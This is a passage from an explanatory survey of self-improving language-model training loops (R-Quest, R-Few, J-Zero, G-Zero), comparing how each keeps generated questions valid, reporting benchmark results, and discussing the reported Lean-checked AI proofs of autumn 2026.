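Before the loop begins, R-Quest, the team's replacement, teaches the Solver to refuse bad questions. GPT-5.6-Sol marked 2,240 of R-Zero's questions as valid or invalid and answered the valid ones. The team reviewed the answers and kept 297 questions for testing. In training, the model earned one point for a correct answer or a correct refusal, and lost half a point for refusing a valid question.

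Once the loop starts, the Solver examines each new question nine times, and a majority vote can reject it. A frozen copy of the base model also compares the question with eight others and rejects it if any of them is essentially the same exercise. A question has about a 43% chance of passing this comparison if 10% of the other questions are of the same type, and about a 6% chance if 30% are. The Challenger earns its usual reward for difficulty only when a question passes both checks.

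After ten rounds, the model averaged 51.92, 5.75 points above the base model and 17.32 above R-Zero. From the fourth round on, at least 94.5% of the generated questions were valid. When the team removed the validity check, the loop again collapsed in later rounds. Removing only the repetition check led to a milder decline, and the model stayed above its starting point.

R-Quest lasted much longer than R-Zero but improved little after the early rounds. Its best score in the first five rounds was 51.64, so the next five added at most 0.28 points. By the end, the Solver's majority answers were right on only about 55% of the valid questions.

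Li and colleagues emphasise that the loop makes no further calls to a stronger model. However, the stronger model's labels stay in the loop, because questions from the initial stage make up 10% of the Solver's training data in every round. These labelled questions seem to have taught the model little mathematics directly, since the initial stage alone raised its average by only 0.9 points. They probably helped mainly by keeping the later questions sound. A run of R-Zero with the same labelled questions mixed in would help to separate this effect from the stabilising effect of having some correct answers in every round.

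### A small set of human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, an earlier attempt to stabilize R-Zero. R-Few takes examples from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers gathered from the web, and uses either 1% or 5% of it. The Challenger receives up to five of these examples before it writes a question. The Solver trains on both the examples and the Challenger's questions, with extra weight on the examples.

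| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

These are averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. Training on 5% of the data gave a slightly higher average than training on all of it with the larger model, but an average 3.6 points lower with the smaller one. R-Few's advantage over R-Zero was fairly modest with both models, and Yu and colleagues say only that R-Few delays the plateau.

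Measurements of the questions show that R-Zero's quickly became less varied and then much longer. The extra length made them harder to answer but did not require deeper reasoning. The examples prevented this in R-Few, whose questions became more difficult while keeping their variety and staying about the same length.

The "minimal" supervision is much less than General-Reasoner used, but not much less than the earlier self-training papers used. One per cent of WebInstruct is about 2,300 examples, similar to the number of questions that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled for R-Quest. Five per cent is about 11,600, more than the 7,500 MATH problems that Singh and colleagues used with a full answer key.

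### J-Zero and the judge it started with

Neither R-Quest nor R-Few addresses open-ended requests, where votes are of no use. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) covers both open-ended requests and tasks where votes work by adding a third model. A Challenger tries to write requests that the Solver will answer badly, the Solver tries to answer them well, and a Judge scores the answers. The Judge trains along with the other two.

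Training a judge on its own scores would reinforce its mistakes, as happened with Meta's judge of the judge. J-Zero instead ranks answers by how the models produced them. In half of the Judge's training pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer. In the other half, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. This combined answer counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

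These assumptions were not always right. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair, and they left out ties. The Solver's answers beat the Challenger's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later. The combined answers won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round, so roughly four in five of those labels were wrong. They won more than half from the fourth round on, and eventually 70% to 80%.

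Qwen3-4B-Base improved through all ten rounds of J-Zero, while R-Zero and G-Zero, another loop without supplied data, peaked after two rounds in the same tests. The title describes J-Zero as working "from Zero Data", but its Judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, the same ready-made reward model used in Language Self-Play. A comparison with a fixed Judge gives some indication of how much the loop depends on preferences the reward model had already learned.

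| Qwen3-4B-Base | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Fixed 8B Judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8B Judge trained in the loop | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| Fixed 3B Judge | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B Judge trained in the loop | 52.62 | 22.33 |

With the 8B Judge, the fixed version produced 82% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. With the 3B Judge, the shares were 93% and 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to produce outputs that an existing reward model scored highly.

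Training the Judge seems to have kept the model improving. The model with a fixed 8B Judge kept pace with the one whose Judge was trained for three rounds, then levelled off. Training also raised the Judge's score on an independent test of reward models from 92.6% to 94.0%. The largest gain was on pairs in which the better answer was the plainer one, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. A Judge that is less influenced by style should be less likely to reward the Solver for worse answers that are more polished.

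These results come from small models, and the benefit varied a good deal. Llama 3.2 3B gained only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

### G-Zero, a loop with almost nothing outside

The purest recent test is G-Zero, which has no judge, vote or answer key. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Proposer writes a request together with a hint. The Generator answers the request without the hint, and the reward measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the model has read the hint. For an answer of T tokens, it is

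(1/T) Σ [log p(token | request) − log p(token | request, hint)],

where each probability also takes account of the answer's earlier tokens. In the filtered training data, the average for each type of request was between 0.04 and 0.06, which means that a hint typically lowered each token's probability by about 5%. The Generator then answers again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer this answer to its original one.

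The formula doesn't determine whether the hint made the answer better, because a misleading hint also makes the original answer less likely. The paper proves a guarantee for an idealised version of the method, but the guarantee is useful only if the hinted answers are better most of the time, which an outside check would have established. Simple filters remove very long, repetitive or badly formatted answers, and the training discards the half of the pairs with the largest shifts.

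The published gains are small. Over two rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base's average score rose from 33.95 to 35.43 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 42.77 to 43.90. In the J-Zero team's tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, G-Zero's scores declined after the second round. So a loop can improve a model for a while with hardly any outside information, but the loops that lasted ten rounds used either a stronger model's labels or a reward model that others had already trained.

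### The proofs of autumn 2026

Much more capable models produced a series of famous proofs in autumn 2026, several with Lean versions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, with a formal version. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, both with Lean versions, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

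Here Lean checks a finished result rather than supplying rewards during training. A model can find a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and then the same model or another one can translate it into Lean. Readers can't tell from the Lean file whether the model's training rewarded formal proofs, correct final answers, another model's grades or some mixture.

AlphaProof is a clearer case because Google DeepMind published how it was rewarded. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 cover only pretraining, so they don't show what checks came later. Zenil and colleagues describe Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra as "neurosymbolic", meaning that they combine neural networks with explicit symbolic methods. A proof in Lean is weak evidence for that description, since an ordinary language model can write Lean too.
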